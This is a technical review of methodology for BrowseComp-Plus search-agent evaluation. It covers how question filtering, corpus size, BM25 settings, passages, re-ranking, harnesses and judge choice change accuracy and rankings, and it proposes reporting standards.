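The 436 excluded questions are not a random sample of BrowseComp. Some of the exclusions clearly improved the test. One question treated the author of a book and an actor of the same name as one person, and 13 others were ambiguous or had several valid answers. The team also removed 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps. But the filtering also favours questions whose evidence o3 can find and a program can download as text. The remaining 830 questions may therefore be easier than the original set, and scores on them should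 not be treated as scores on all of BrowseComp. Testing one live-web agent separately on the kept and excluded questions would show how much the filtering affects scores.

Some relevant documents in the corpus probably have no label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and accept the same compromise as TREC. Unlabeled relevant documents are most likely to be among the distractors, because the team found those by searching for the clues. A page returned for a clue may well support it, and the team does not report checking the distractors for relevance.

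Missing labels affect evidence recall more than accuracy, since an agent can still answer from an unlabelled page. They may be one reason GPT-5-mini has 80.0% accuracy but only 54.5% recall on the leaderboard. The agent may also not need evidence for every clue, it may remember the answer, or its custom tool may record retrieved documents differently. The recall figures alone are therefore not enough to conclude that it searches worse than the original GPT-5 run.

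Missing labels may matter less for ranking retrievers. *Q2D-Web* (Bykov, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on another benchmark using three sets of labels, one of which included a language model's judgments of previously unlabelled documents. The ranking changed little across the three sets. This may not hold for search agents, because the study used existing queries and an agent writes new ones in response to what it finds.

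The evidence may also favour pages that o3 finds easily, which could help o3 and similar models if they tend to search for the same kinds of pages. BrowseComp-Plus acknowledges this bias too, but notes that annotators edited or replaced many of the documents. Collecting evidence again with a different model and comparing recall under both sets of labels would test for this bias.

### A small corpus built around the questions

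The 830 questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, so up to one in twenty documents in the corpus is evidence for at least one question. On the real web, the share would be close to zero. Most of the distractors also come from searches for the questions' clues, so the corpus has unusually many documents on some topics and none on others.

In reply, Chen and colleagues added educational web pages from the public FineWeb-Edu collection, bringing the corpus to 9,771,311 documents, almost 100 times its original size. (In the first version of the paper, they mistakenly described it as ten times larger.) They conclude that the ranking of retrievers and agents stays the same. The dense retriever does remain ahead of BM25, but its lead falls from 6.5 to 3.6 points for Search-R1 and from 6.9 to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B.

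The dense retriever gets worse because some of the new pages rank above the evidence. BM25 gets better, probably because it gives more weight to rare words and can estimate their rarity more accurately in a larger collection. In the original corpus, words from the clues may be unusually common, so BM25 would give them less weight. If so, the small corpus exaggerates the advantage of dense retrieval.

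This test of corpus size included only the two weakest agents, both of which rarely search more than once or twice, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-5 would keep its lead over o3. The added pages are also general educational text, so they are probably easier to reject than new pages about the same people and places would be.

Corpus size affects some search methods more than others. Lee and colleagues enlarged the corpus from 100,195 to 400,000 documents and tested an agent that reads the files directly with command-line tools instead of using an index. Its accuracy fell sharply, while an agent using BM25 with their improved index stayed about as accurate. Comparing the two only on the original corpus would therefore make direct reading look better than it is on a larger one.

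Vuong and colleagues test search agents on much larger collections. GPT-5.4 scores 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, but 51.3% on 232 related questions over 6 million Wikipedia articles and 68.4% on 57 questions over 553 million web documents. CORE's lead over the second-best harness is 3.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 8.6 on the Wikipedia questions and 12.3 on the web questions. These results suggest that differences between strong systems can be hard to see on a small corpus, but the questions change along with the corpus, and a 12.3-point lead on 57 questions is a difference of seven questions. The 57 questions come from BrowseComp-Plus, so running the same agents on them over both corpora would separate the effect of corpus size from the effect of question choice.

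## BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus: how retriever settings and tools change the ranking

Papers that use BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus can still give their agents very different search results. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on all 830 questions in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*. The model scored 25.9% with the BM25 settings from the original benchmark paper and 50.6% after they changed BM25's two parameters. With the original parameters but the documents split into passages, it scored 57.2%.

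Chen and colleagues found that a dense retriever beat BM25 with all ten of their agents. Later results show that this ranking depends on settings that the name "BM25" does not specify.

### How BM25 scores a document

*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives the formula as

score(q, d) = Σ_t IDF(t) × f / (f + k1 × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The sum is over the words t in the query. Each word t appears f times in the document d, which has length |d|, and avgdl is the average document length in the corpus. The corpus has N documents, of which n contain t. IDF gives more weight to words that appear in fewer documents. Some versions also multiply the score by k1 + 1, which does not affect the ranking.

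The parameter k1 controls how much repeating a query word raises a document's score. When k1 is small, the first mention contributes most of the score that word can add. The parameter b controls the penalty for document length, from none at 0 to fully proportional at 1.

Anserini, a widely used open-source search toolkit, defaults to k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4 for BM25. Pi-Serini, the agent in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, uses k1 = 25 and b = 1. BrowseComp-Plus has 100,195 documents, which average 5,179 words. A word that appears in 100 of them has an IDF of 6.90.

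| Document length | Mentions | Score with k1 = 0.9, b = 0.4 | Score with k1 = 25, b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 words | 1 | 4.38 | 2.02 |
| 500 words | 5 | 6.19 | 4.66 |
| 5,000 words | 1 | 3.66 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 words | 5 | 5.86 | 1.18 |
| 5,000 words | 10 | 6.34 | 2.02 |

With the default values, a 5,000-word page that mentions a search word five times ranks above a 500-word page that mentions it once. The tuned values reverse that order. When b is 1, only the density of the word matters, so ten mentions in 5,000 words score the same as one in 500.

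The difference is larger for queries with several words. Suppose a query has three words that are all this rare. With the defaults, a 5,000-word page that mentions each of them once, perhaps in unrelated paragraphs, scores 10.97, while a 500-word page that uses one of them five times scores 6.19. With the tuned values, the long page scores 0.82 and the short page 4.66. The defaults therefore favour long pages, which contain more words of every kind. BrowseComp-Plus has many long pages. Its median document has about 2,000 tokens, but a tenth of its documents have more than about 14,000.

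### Pi-Serini

Pi-Serini retrieves up to 1,000 documents per search but shows the model only five excerpts at first. The model can then page through the other results or read a document 200 lines at a time. After 210 seconds, the program blocks these tools and tells the model to answer. It ends the run at 300 seconds.

With GPT-5 and BM25, accuracy rises from 58.3% in the run that Chen and colleagues released to 74.6% in Pi-Serini. That is slightly above the 73.0% of their run with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The Pi-Serini team rescored both released runs with its own judge. The cost of a full run falls from $400 to $95. With GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini reaches 83.1%.

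The BM25 parameters, retrieval depth, tools, time limit and prompt all changed together, so the 16-point gain cannot be attributed to BM25 tuning alone. Pi-Serini was also not run with a dense retriever, so Pi-Serini's 1.6-point lead over the released dense run does not show that BM25 matches dense retrieval in the same harness.

Some of the changes can be separated using tests with GPT-5.4 on 100 questions:

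| k1, b | Limit | Accuracy | Evidence retrieved | Evidence shown to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 300 seconds | 64.0 | 84.6 | 50.7 |
| 25, 1 | 300 seconds | 82.0 | 95.7 | 70.4 |
| 25, 1 | 3,600 seconds | 83.0 | 96.8 | 79.0 |
| 25, 1 | 100 iterations | 76.0 | 97.3 | 73.5 |

Tuning has the clearest effect, at 18 points. Allowing twelve times as much time adds only one point. The 100-iteration limit used in earlier studies gives a lower score of 76.0%. That row also has a second accuracy figure of 92.7%, apparently for answered questions only, which would mean that about 18 of the 100 runs ended without an answer. The time limit may therefore help mainly by making the model answer before the run ends.

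The experiment measured how retrieval depth affects recall, but not accuracy. Retrieving 1,000 documents per search instead of 5 raised the share of evidence retrieved from 70.5% to 95.8%. The share of evidence shown to the model peaked at 74.7%, with 50 documents per search. Most of the extra evidence stays in the cache because agents rarely look past the first results. GPT-5 opens another page of results only 0.2 times per question.

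The paper's headline recall figures are misleading because GPT-5.5's 94.7% counts documents that the program retrieved but the model never saw, whereas in the released runs the model saw every document the search returned. In Pi-Serini, GPT-5 saw 62.7% of the evidence, compared with 61.7% in the released BM25 run and 79.0% in the released dense run.

GPT-5 scored 16 points higher than in the released BM25 run after seeing almost the same share of the evidence documents, most likely because it could read more of each document. It opened 3.9 documents per question, while the released agent saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. No ablation removes the reading tool, so its contribution has not been measured.

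Pi-Serini also makes a weak comparison with dense retrieval. GPT-5.2 scores 70.5% in Pi-Serini but 45.1% with the dense retriever in the study by Meng and colleagues. Pi-Serini takes this as a sign that dense retrieval need not give better answers. But much of the gap comes from the stopping rule, because 354 of the 830 dense runs reached the 100-iteration limit and scored zero. Accuracy on the other 476 questions works out at about 79%, though those questions were probably easier.

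### Did the tuning use the test questions?

Both studies tuned BM25 on questions they also used for evaluation. The Pi-Serini team tuned k1 and b on 100 of the benchmark's 830 questions, then reported accuracy on all 830. Meng and colleagues tuned on all 830 because the benchmark has no validation set, and they advise caution when comparing tuned BM25 with other retrievers.

They also tested values that other researchers had chosen for MS MARCO, a different document collection. This helps to show how much of the gain depends on the test questions:

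| Indexed text | k1, b | Source of the values | Evidence recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full document | 0.9, 0.4 | toolkit defaults | 36.6 | 25.9 |
| Full document | 3.8, 0.87 | MS MARCO | 60.1 | 44.3 |
| Full document | 10, 1 | BrowseComp-Plus questions | 64.7 | 50.6 |
| First 512 tokens | 0.9, 0.4 | toolkit defaults | 64.2 | 51.3 |

The borrowed values provide 18.4 of the 24.7 points gained by tuning, without using any test questions. The other 6.3 points may include some overfitting, but probably not much, because the best values depend mainly on document length and a wide range of k1 values works well. But Pi-Serini's lead over the dense run with GPT-5 is only about 13 questions, small enough that tuning could have produced it. Scoring both runs on the 730 questions outside the tuning sample would be a fairer test.

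The last row of the table shows that indexing only the start of each document works as well as tuning. One likely reason is that the agent reads only the first 512 tokens of each result. If BM25 ranks a page highly because of a passage further down, the agent never sees that passage.

*GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark for finding Greek statutes, has a good solution to the tuning problem. Its main results use default parameters, and results with parameters tuned on the test questions appear only as "oracle upper bounds". But its defaults are k1 = 1.5 and b = 0.75 because it uses a different software library, so "default BM25" doesn't fully specify the settings.

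### Passages, whole documents and re-ranking

Meng and colleagues also compared retrievers on passages. They split the corpus into 2.77 million passages of at most 250 words and prefixed each with its document's title. They ran two agents, gpt-oss-20b and Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash, with five retrievers. RepLLaMA and Qwen3-Embedding-8B are dense retrievers that represent each text as one vector. ColBERTv2 uses late interaction, like LightOn's retriever. SPLADE-v3 matches words as BM25 does, but a neural network sets their weights and adds related words.

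The table gives accuracy with five results per search. BM25 has its default parameters throughout, and "reader" means a tool for opening whole documents.

| Retriever | gpt-oss, documents | gpt-oss, documents and reader | gpt-oss, passages | GLM, documents | GLM, documents and reader | GLM, passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 25.9 | 30.1 | **57.2** | 19.6 | 26.3 | 44.5 |
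| SPLADE-v3 | 47.6 | 52.9 | 51.6 | **44.8** | 52.5 | **46.6** |
| ColBERTv2 | **48.1** | **53.8** | 52.1 | 43.0 | **53.5** | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 45.6 | 35.7 |
| RepLLaMA | 36.3 | 39.9 | 40.6 | 33.0 | 40.7 | 33.1 |

Switching from documents to passages moves BM25 from last place to first with gpt-oss-20b and from last to third with GLM-4.7-Flash. SPLADE-v3 and ColBERTv2 beat both of the much larger dense models in every column, so a bigger encoder is not necessarily better for an agent.

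Part of the gain from passages comes from their length and has little to do with ranking. They are shorter than the 512-token extracts, so they fill the model's context more slowly. With BM25, gpt-oss-20b finished 97% of the questions when using passages but only 81% when using documents. Unfinished questions count as wrong.

Re-ranking, in which a second model reads the query together with each candidate text, also has a large effect. When monoT5-3B reordered the top 50 BM25 passages, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 68.9%. Reordering only the top 10 raised it to 63.1%, about half of that gain. The three re-rankers tested, monoT5-3B, RankLLaMA-7B and Rank1-7B, gave accuracies within about a point of one another with 50 BM25 passages. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, monoT5-3B raised accuracy even more, from 41.7% to 55.9%, but this was still well below the 68.9% reached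 with BM25.

### Why dense retrievers can lose

Agents often write queries like those that people type into a web search engine. For example, gpt-oss-20b searched for `"90+7" attendance 61700`. Many neural retrievers were trained on questions written in ordinary sentences, so they may handle such queries poorly.

To test this, Meng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each query as a question. Given only a query about football and an attendance of 61,880, the model wrote a question about what the number was. Given the agent's reasoning as well, it wrote a question about which match had that attendance. The questions written with the reasoning raised accuracy from 41.7% to 45.9% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and from 51.6% to 55.7% with SPLADE-v3, but lowered it by 1.5 points with BM25. The mismatch is therefore real, but correcting it closes only about a quarter of the original gap between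 Qwen3-Embedding-8B and BM25.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also found an advantage for BM25, this time in scientific literature. Their benchmark has 1,200 questions and about 200,000 papers. They tested the open research agent DR Tulu with each of three retrievers: BM25 and two based on language models.

| Retriever | Short questions, 5 results | Short questions, 10 results | Open-ended, 5 results | Open-ended, 10 results |
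| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 75.8 | 81.2 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 46.9 | 63.0 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| ReasonIR | 38.7 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 26.2 |

The paper's headline result, a BM25 lead of about 30%, applies only to the short questions, which ask for one particular paper. On those questions, BM25's lead over gte-Qwen2 falls from 29 points with five results to 18 with ten. On open-ended questions, which ask for a set of relevant papers, gte-Qwen2 is slightly ahead.

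Hu and colleagues attribute BM25's success mainly to DR Tulu's keyword queries, but results in their appendix weaken this explanation. The 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 writes its queries in natural language, yet it scored 35.0% with BM25 and 17.5% with gte-Qwen2. The questions may matter more, because many give the exact titles of papers that the target paper cites, and BM25 can match those titles in the target paper's reference list. Removing clues about related papers hurt DR Tulu's BM25 score more than removing any other kind of clue.

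The appendix also suggests why dense retrieval originally beat BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus. The encoder read only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, while BM25 indexed the whole text. Since the answer is usually near the start, the shorter input may have removed irrelevant material. BM25 did well when it indexed only the first 512 tokens, which supports this explanation.

### Searching text with shell tools

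An agent can also search without a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command line and the raw text files. The agents could use programs such as grep, which finds every line containing a given string, and combine commands to narrow the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% on BrowseComp-Plus this way, compared with 69.0% when it used Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But the harness also changed, because the command-line agent ran inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

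In a smaller test on 100 questions, GPT-5.4 nano scored 32% with BM25, 45% with the dense retriever, 61% with only grep and file reading, and 73% with an open shell. The open-shell agent found 28% of the gold documents on average, compared with 57% for the agent using the dense retriever. It apparently made better use of the documents it found because it could search within them.

The weak BM25 baseline exaggerates the benefit of the shell. Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, rebuilt that baseline with a tool for opening whole documents. On their sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.4 nano scored 65% with BM25 and 71% with the shell, a lead of 6 points compared with 41 in the other study.

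The order also depends on the model. GPT-5.4-mini did better with the shell (78% vs. 68%), but Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro did worse (60% vs. 73%) because 18 of its shell runs reached the 90-minute limit. The team ran these tests on a MacBook Air, four questions at a time, and the computer's speed can affect accuracy when there is a time limit.

Shell search also loses accuracy as the corpus grows, as Lee and colleagues found. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the same 150 questions with two versions of a simulated company archive. With 1,144 documents, the agent scored 87.1 with file-search tools and 90.1 with a BM25 tool. With 511,959 documents, it scored 36.9 and 69.4. The model, harness and budget stayed the same, so nearly all of the 32.5-point gap on the larger archive comes from the search tool and its instructions.

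The harness affects the score even when every agent searches files. On the small archive, Wang and colleagues ran one model in three file-search harnesses, and it scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) compares six ways of giving Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B access to the BrowseComp-Plus documents. Accuracy on 100 questions ranges from 71% to 84%.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi et al., 2026) varied how search results reached the model, using 116 questions about long chat histories. When GPT-5.4 received results directly in OpenAI's Codex tool, grep beat vector search 93.1% to 75.9%. When Codex saved the results to a file for the model to open, vector search won 67.2% to 55.2%.

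The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with grep in a custom harness but 76.7% in Claude Code. This is weaker evidence because in the paper's second experiment, also with the full chat histories, Opus scored 94.0% with grep in Claude Code. Something other than the named harness must have changed between the experiments.

### What a retriever specification must contain

A reader needs enough detail to rebuild the ranked list and to know which parts of it the model saw. Most of the necessary items have a measured effect on accuracy:

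| Item | What to report | Example of its effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text unit | documents or passages, passage length, overlap, titles | 25.9 to 57.2 (BM25, gpt-oss-20b) |
| Indexed portion | maximum number of tokens per text | 25.9 to 51.3 (BM25, gpt-oss-20b) |
| Lexical parameters | software and version, word processing, k1, b, and how the team chose them | 25.9 to 50.6 (BM25, gpt-oss-20b) |
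| Encoder | exact model version, instruction added to queries, any query rewriting | 41.7 to 45.9 (query rewriting, Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| Index type | exact or approximate search, with settings | not measured in these studies |
| Depth | number of texts retrieved, re-ranked and shown | 46.9 to 63.0 (gte-Qwen2 in *SAGE*, 5 to 10 results) |
| Truncation and reading | length of each result, tools for reading further | 47.6 to 52.9 (SPLADE-v3 with a reader) |
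| Re-ranking | model version, input format and number of candidates | 57.2 to 68.9 (BM25 with monoT5-3B) |

The instruction matters because some encoders are designed to take a short description of the task before each query. Leaving it out changes the query's vector, although the model's name stays the same. The index type matters because an exact index compares the query with every vector, while an approximate one skips most of them to save time and can miss a close match.

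Pi-Serini's specification, for example, would begin with its retriever, Anserini BM25 over whole documents, with k1 = 25 and b = 1, values chosen with 100 test questions. It would also state that the system retrieves 1,000 documents, shows five at first and ten per further page, reads 200 lines per step, and uses no re-ranker. The paper gives all these details and the version of the code.

A description of the harness should include the software that runs the model. In the original benchmark paper, gpt-oss-20b scored 34.6% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Meng and colleagues got 42.1% with the same model and retriever, and another team got 42.2%. They attribute the higher scores to newer versions of vLLM, the program that served the model.

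### One mandatory encoder or two retrievers

The choice of retriever could decide which agent wins a shared benchmark. On passages, gpt-oss-20b leads GLM-4.7-Flash by 12.7 points with BM25 and by 5.0 with SPLADE-v3. On whole documents with a reader, the two agents are within a point of each other with all four neural retrievers. The simplest rule would be to make everyone use one encoder with one fixed specification, so that all agents search under the same conditions and each team pays for only one run. But the benchmark could then report either a clear winner or a tie, depending on the set-up chosen.

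A single encoder would also favour agents trained with it, and replacing it once it was outdated would make new scores incomparable with earlier ones. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing retrievers in isolation hides their value to an agent, and it evaluates lexical, general-purpose and reasoning-oriented retrievers inside agent workflows. The same reasoning supports testing an agent with more than one kind of retriever.

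Testing each agent with two fixed retrievers seems the better standard, using BM25 over passages and a frozen version of one neural retriever. Leading with both is much stronger evidence that an agent searches better. If it leads with only one, the paper should limit its claim to that retriever. The second run doubles the cost of testing, but not of training. A full Pi-Serini run cost between $29 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and $292 with GPT-5.5, so many teams can afford a second run.

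A team that can do only one run should use BM25 over passages, with parameters fixed in advance. BM25 needs no GPU and doesn't depend on a company keeping an encoder available. But it favours agents that search with exact names and phrases, so a narrow lead under BM25 alone would be weak evidence that an agent searches better in general.

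## One set of answers, several scoring rules

An agent's answers depend on its documents, retriever and harness, but the share counted as correct also depends on the scoring rule. The rule's effect is easy to isolate because anyone with the saved answers can rescore them under a different rule without rerunning the agent.

Chen and colleagues released the answers from their BrowseComp-Plus runs, which they had scored with GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* later rescored four of those runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Chen and colleagues also tried two other scoring rules, a Qwen3-32B judge and containment match, which accepts a response if the reference answer appears anywhere in it.

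### The same answers under four rules

| Agent and retriever | Containment match | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, BM25 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5, dense | 65.2 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| o3, BM25 | 45.8 | 49.3 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| o3, dense | 60.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, dense | 33.7 | 36.7 | 37.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1, dense | 34.5 | 35.4 | 36.4 | – |
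| Search-R1-32B, dense | 11.8 | 10.4 | 11.1 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, dense | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.7 | – |

All the scores in a row are for the same set of answers. For GPT-5 with the dense retriever, the highest and lowest scores are 7.8 points apart, or 65 of the 830 questions. Most of that gap comes from containment match, while the three judges' scores are within 3 points of one another. Replacing exact match with a judge can have a much larger effect. It added almost 20 points to ReSearch's HotpotQA score.

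Comparisons within one column are fairly safe. For both GPT-5 and o3, the dense retriever leads BM25 by 13 to 16 points under every rule. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B also rank the ten original agents in the same order with either retriever, apart from ties.

Comparisons between columns are unreliable. GPT-5's 74.6% in Pi-Serini is 4.5 points above its published score with the dense retriever, but only 1.6 points above the rescored figure. The change of judge accounts for nearly two thirds of the apparent lead.

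The prompt changed along with the model. Chen and colleagues tell the judge to accept numbers within a small margin of error and to reject any answer that is inconsistent or ambiguous. Pi-Serini's prompt allows harmless differences in wording and added correct detail, but for numbers it mentions only differences of form. The scores therefore can't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex would accept more answers than GPT-4.1 with the same instructions.

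Qwen3-32B is now the standard judge for BrowseComp-Plus. It is the preferred judge on the leaderboard, and Lee and colleagues describe it as part of the official protocol. It gave higher scores than GPT-4.1 in 32 of 36 runs, and the largest difference was 2.4 points. Neither model shows a clear bias towards its own answers. Qwen3-32B gives GPT-4.1's answers a higher score than GPT-4.1 does, and it scores its own answers at most 0.4 points higher than GPT-4.1 does.

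A change of judge can also make a rerun seem not to match the original. Lee and colleagues report 44.9% for gpt-oss-120B with the dense retriever, 2 points above the original 42.9%. The original run scores 44.1% when Qwen3-32B is the judge, which reduces the gap to 0.8 points.

### Why o3's calibration error jumped

Rescoring had a much larger effect on calibration error, the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy. For o3, the error rose from 12.6 to 39.1 with BM25 and from 16.8 to 32.7 with the dense retriever. But for GPT-5, it stayed at 13.5 with BM25 and rose only from 9.1 to 9.7 with the dense retriever.

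A common version of the measure sorts answers into groups b by stated confidence:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the group and N is the total number of answers. The jump could come from the judge's verdicts, the formula or the recorded confidences. The verdicts are an unlikely cause, because o3's accuracy with BM25 changed by less than 2 points. A new formula would probably have changed GPT-5's figures too, so the recorded confidences are the most likely cause.

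The two judge prompts handle confidence differently. Chen and colleagues tell the judge to copy the agent's confidence from the response, or to write 100 if the response gives none. The Pi-Serini team's prompt asks for a "confidence" between 0 and 100 but doesn't specify whose, so the judge could enter its own certainty about the verdict. The judge can't have done this for every answer, because if all the recorded confidences had been near 100, GPT-5's calibration error with BM25 would be about 42, not 13.5.

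The most likely explanation is that a program recorded the agent's stated confidence where it could read it and a high value where it could not, and that it failed to read o3's confidence more often. Neither paper explains the jump, so this is an inference, but a small example shows that such failures could produce a large enough increase. If an agent gives 50 right answers with 90% confidence and 50 wrong ones with 10% confidence, its calibration error is 10 points. If the program misses the confidence on 30 of the wrong answers and records 100% for each, the error rises to 37 points.

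With BM25, o3 looked slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 in the original scoring and almost three times worse after rescoring. Replacing a missing confidence with 100 treats a formatting problem as overconfidence, so a paper that reports calibration error should exclude answers without a confidence and state how many there were.

### Five answers and two rankings

In the following made-up example, changing the scoring rule reverses the ranking of two agents. Agent A gives the five answers in the table. Agent B answers the same five questions. Two of its answers match the reference exactly, and the other three are wrong and share no words with it. The last column assumes a judge that works as intended.

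| Case | Reference | Agent A's answer | Exact match | Containment match | Token F1 | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alias | Muhammad Ali | Cassius Clay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extra words | Marie Curie | the physicist Marie Curie | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Date format | 12 March 1984 | March 12, 1984 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged list | Lisbon | Lisbon, Porto or Braga | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
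| Partial set | Norway, Sweden, Denmark | Norway and Sweden | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| **Agent A, average** | | | **0%** | **40%** | **57%** | **60%** |
| **Agent B, average** | | | **40%** | **40%** | **40%** | **40%** |

Agent B wins by 40 points under exact match, ties under containment match and loses by 20 points under the judge. Token F1 ranks the agents in the same order as the judge, but partly for the wrong reasons, since it scores the correct alias 0 and the hedged list 0.40.

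Containment match gives full credit to a hedged list of answers, so an agent could raise its score by naming every candidate it had considered. On BrowseComp-Plus, the response also includes an explanation, which may mention the right answer only to reject it and still earn credit. The problem is worse for very short reference answers, because a plain text search for "7" also matches "2017".

The real results include a similar reversal. With the dense retriever, GPT-4.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 6 questions under containment match but trails it by 11 when GPT-4.1 is the judge. Search-R1 leads Qwen3-32B by 17 questions under containment match but ties with it under the same judge. The judge must have rejected at least 12 of Search-R1's responses that contained the reference answer. The scores in these pairs are close, though, and GPT-5 and o3 stay in first and second place under all the rules.

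### Exact match and F1 on BrowseComp-Plus

Some papers score BrowseComp-Plus answers without a judge. In *CAFE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model that can ask for feedback during a search. The same model, acting as critic, writes the feedback. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scores 7.7 on exact match and 10.6 on token F1.

In the original benchmark results, Qwen3-32B scores 10.4% with the dense retriever and GPT-4.1 as the judge. CAFE's exact match of 7.7 and F1 of 10.6 can't be meaningfully compared with that figure. A judge would accept nearly every exact match, so 7.7 is a rough lower limit for CAFE's judged accuracy. But 10.6 is not an upper limit, because a correct answer that uses an alias can have an F1 of zero.

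CAFE also uses a different prompt, which asks for only a word, phrase or number as the final answer and so suits exact-match scoring. The standard BrowseComp-Plus format is longer, so a program would have to extract the answer line first, and a faulty extraction would look like a wrong answer.

The figures are still useful for comparisons within the paper. Under the same scoring rules, exact match rises from 4.4 for the untrained model to 6.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 7.7 with the full method. Some of that gain could come from learning to phrase answers more briefly, and scoring the answers with a judge would help rule that out.

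CAFE's rank on the seven older question sets also depends on the metric. On average, it leads Gemini 2.5 Flash on exact match (52.5 to 50.5) but trails slightly on F1 (60.7 to 60.9). The reversal is clearer on Natural Questions, where CAFE leads by 1.0 point on exact match and trails by 3.8 on F1. Gemini had no task-specific training, so it may give more answers that are correct but longer than the reference. It may also give more answers that are only partly right. Judging the saved answers would show which explanation is correct.

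### Questions with several correct items

Some questions ask for a complete set, such as every country that meets a condition. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes 71 questions from the DeepSearchQA benchmark, 39 of which have sets as answers. Its main score requires the agent's set to contain every item in the reference set and no others. The dataset lists accepted aliases for the items, so an agent need not use the reference's exact names.

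GPT-6.1 Sol scores 90.1% under this rule, Qwen 3.5 9B 39.4% and Gemma 4 31B 38.0%. Accepting sets that are incomplete but otherwise correct adds 2.8 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 14.1 for Qwen and 15.5 for Gemma. This reduces GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the two open-weight models from about 51 points to about 39.

Incomplete sets account for about a quarter of each model's failures under the strict rule. They make up 2 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 7 failures, and 10 or 11 of the 43 or 44 failures for each of the two open-weight models. The open-weight models therefore gain more from the lenient rule mainly because they fail more often, rather than because they are especially prone to stopping too early.

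The lenient rule is weak as a main score because an agent with high confidence in one item could return only that item and receive full credit. The strict rule is too harsh, since it gives a set with nine of ten items the same score as an empty answer. Set F1, which applies the F1 formula to items instead of words, falls between them. If the reference has four items and the agent returns three of them with no errors, precision is 1, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86, while the strict rule gives 0 and the lenient rule gives 1.

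A user who needs every item should care most about the strict score, but that score is fair only if the reference set is complete, because an agent that finds a correct item missing from the set scores zero. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues search for missing items before they accept a question, but they describe the result as a best-effort judgment, not proof. Publishing the strict score with precision and recall would show whether an agent misses items or adds wrong ones.

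### How often judges are wrong

There is little evidence on how often judges agree with people on BrowseComp-Plus. Chen and colleagues inspected some answers and found that the judges handled differences in format better than containment match did, but they do not report a rate of agreement between judges and people. The Pi-Serini team does not report one for GPT-5.3-Codex either.

In the rescored runs, GPT-4.1 accepts 582 of the answers GPT-5 gave with the dense retriever, and GPT-5.3-Codex accepts 606. The two judges therefore disagree on at least 24 answers, or 2.9%. If each answer is either right or wrong, one judge is mistaken on each of those. The judges could disagree on many more answers, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

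Errors of this size matter less if they affect all agents equally. Let a be the true accuracy, m the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

If the judge rejects 3% of right answers (m) and accepts 2% of wrong ones (f) for both agents, a true lead of 10 points appears as 9.5, and the ranking does not change. But if both agents are right 70% of the time, and the judge rejects 3% of one agent's right answers and 6% of the other's, the first agent appears 2.1 points better. This could happen if one agent gives bare names and the other gives long, qualified answers. A single agreement rate for the whole benchmark would not reveal the problem, so a human check should sample answers from each agent.

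The wording of the judge prompts could cause grading errors. The Pi-Serini team's prompt forbids outside knowledge, so a judge that followed it strictly would reject "Cassius Clay" when the reference answer is "Muhammad Ali". The original prompt allows a margin of error, which is sensible for a measured distance but risky for a year or a count, where a difference of one makes the answer wrong. Both prompts tell the judge to compare answers and not to solve the question, so it also repeats any mistake in the reference answer.

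*Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) reviews 63 papers on evaluating retrieval-augmented generation and describes two ways to test an automatic evaluator: compare its judgments with human labels, or give it answers that contain known errors. The second would take little work here. A team could take 100 reference answers, rewrite them as aliases, reformatted dates, hedged lists and partial sets, and count the judge's mistakes by type. People would then need to check only a sample of real answers, plus those on which two judges disagree.

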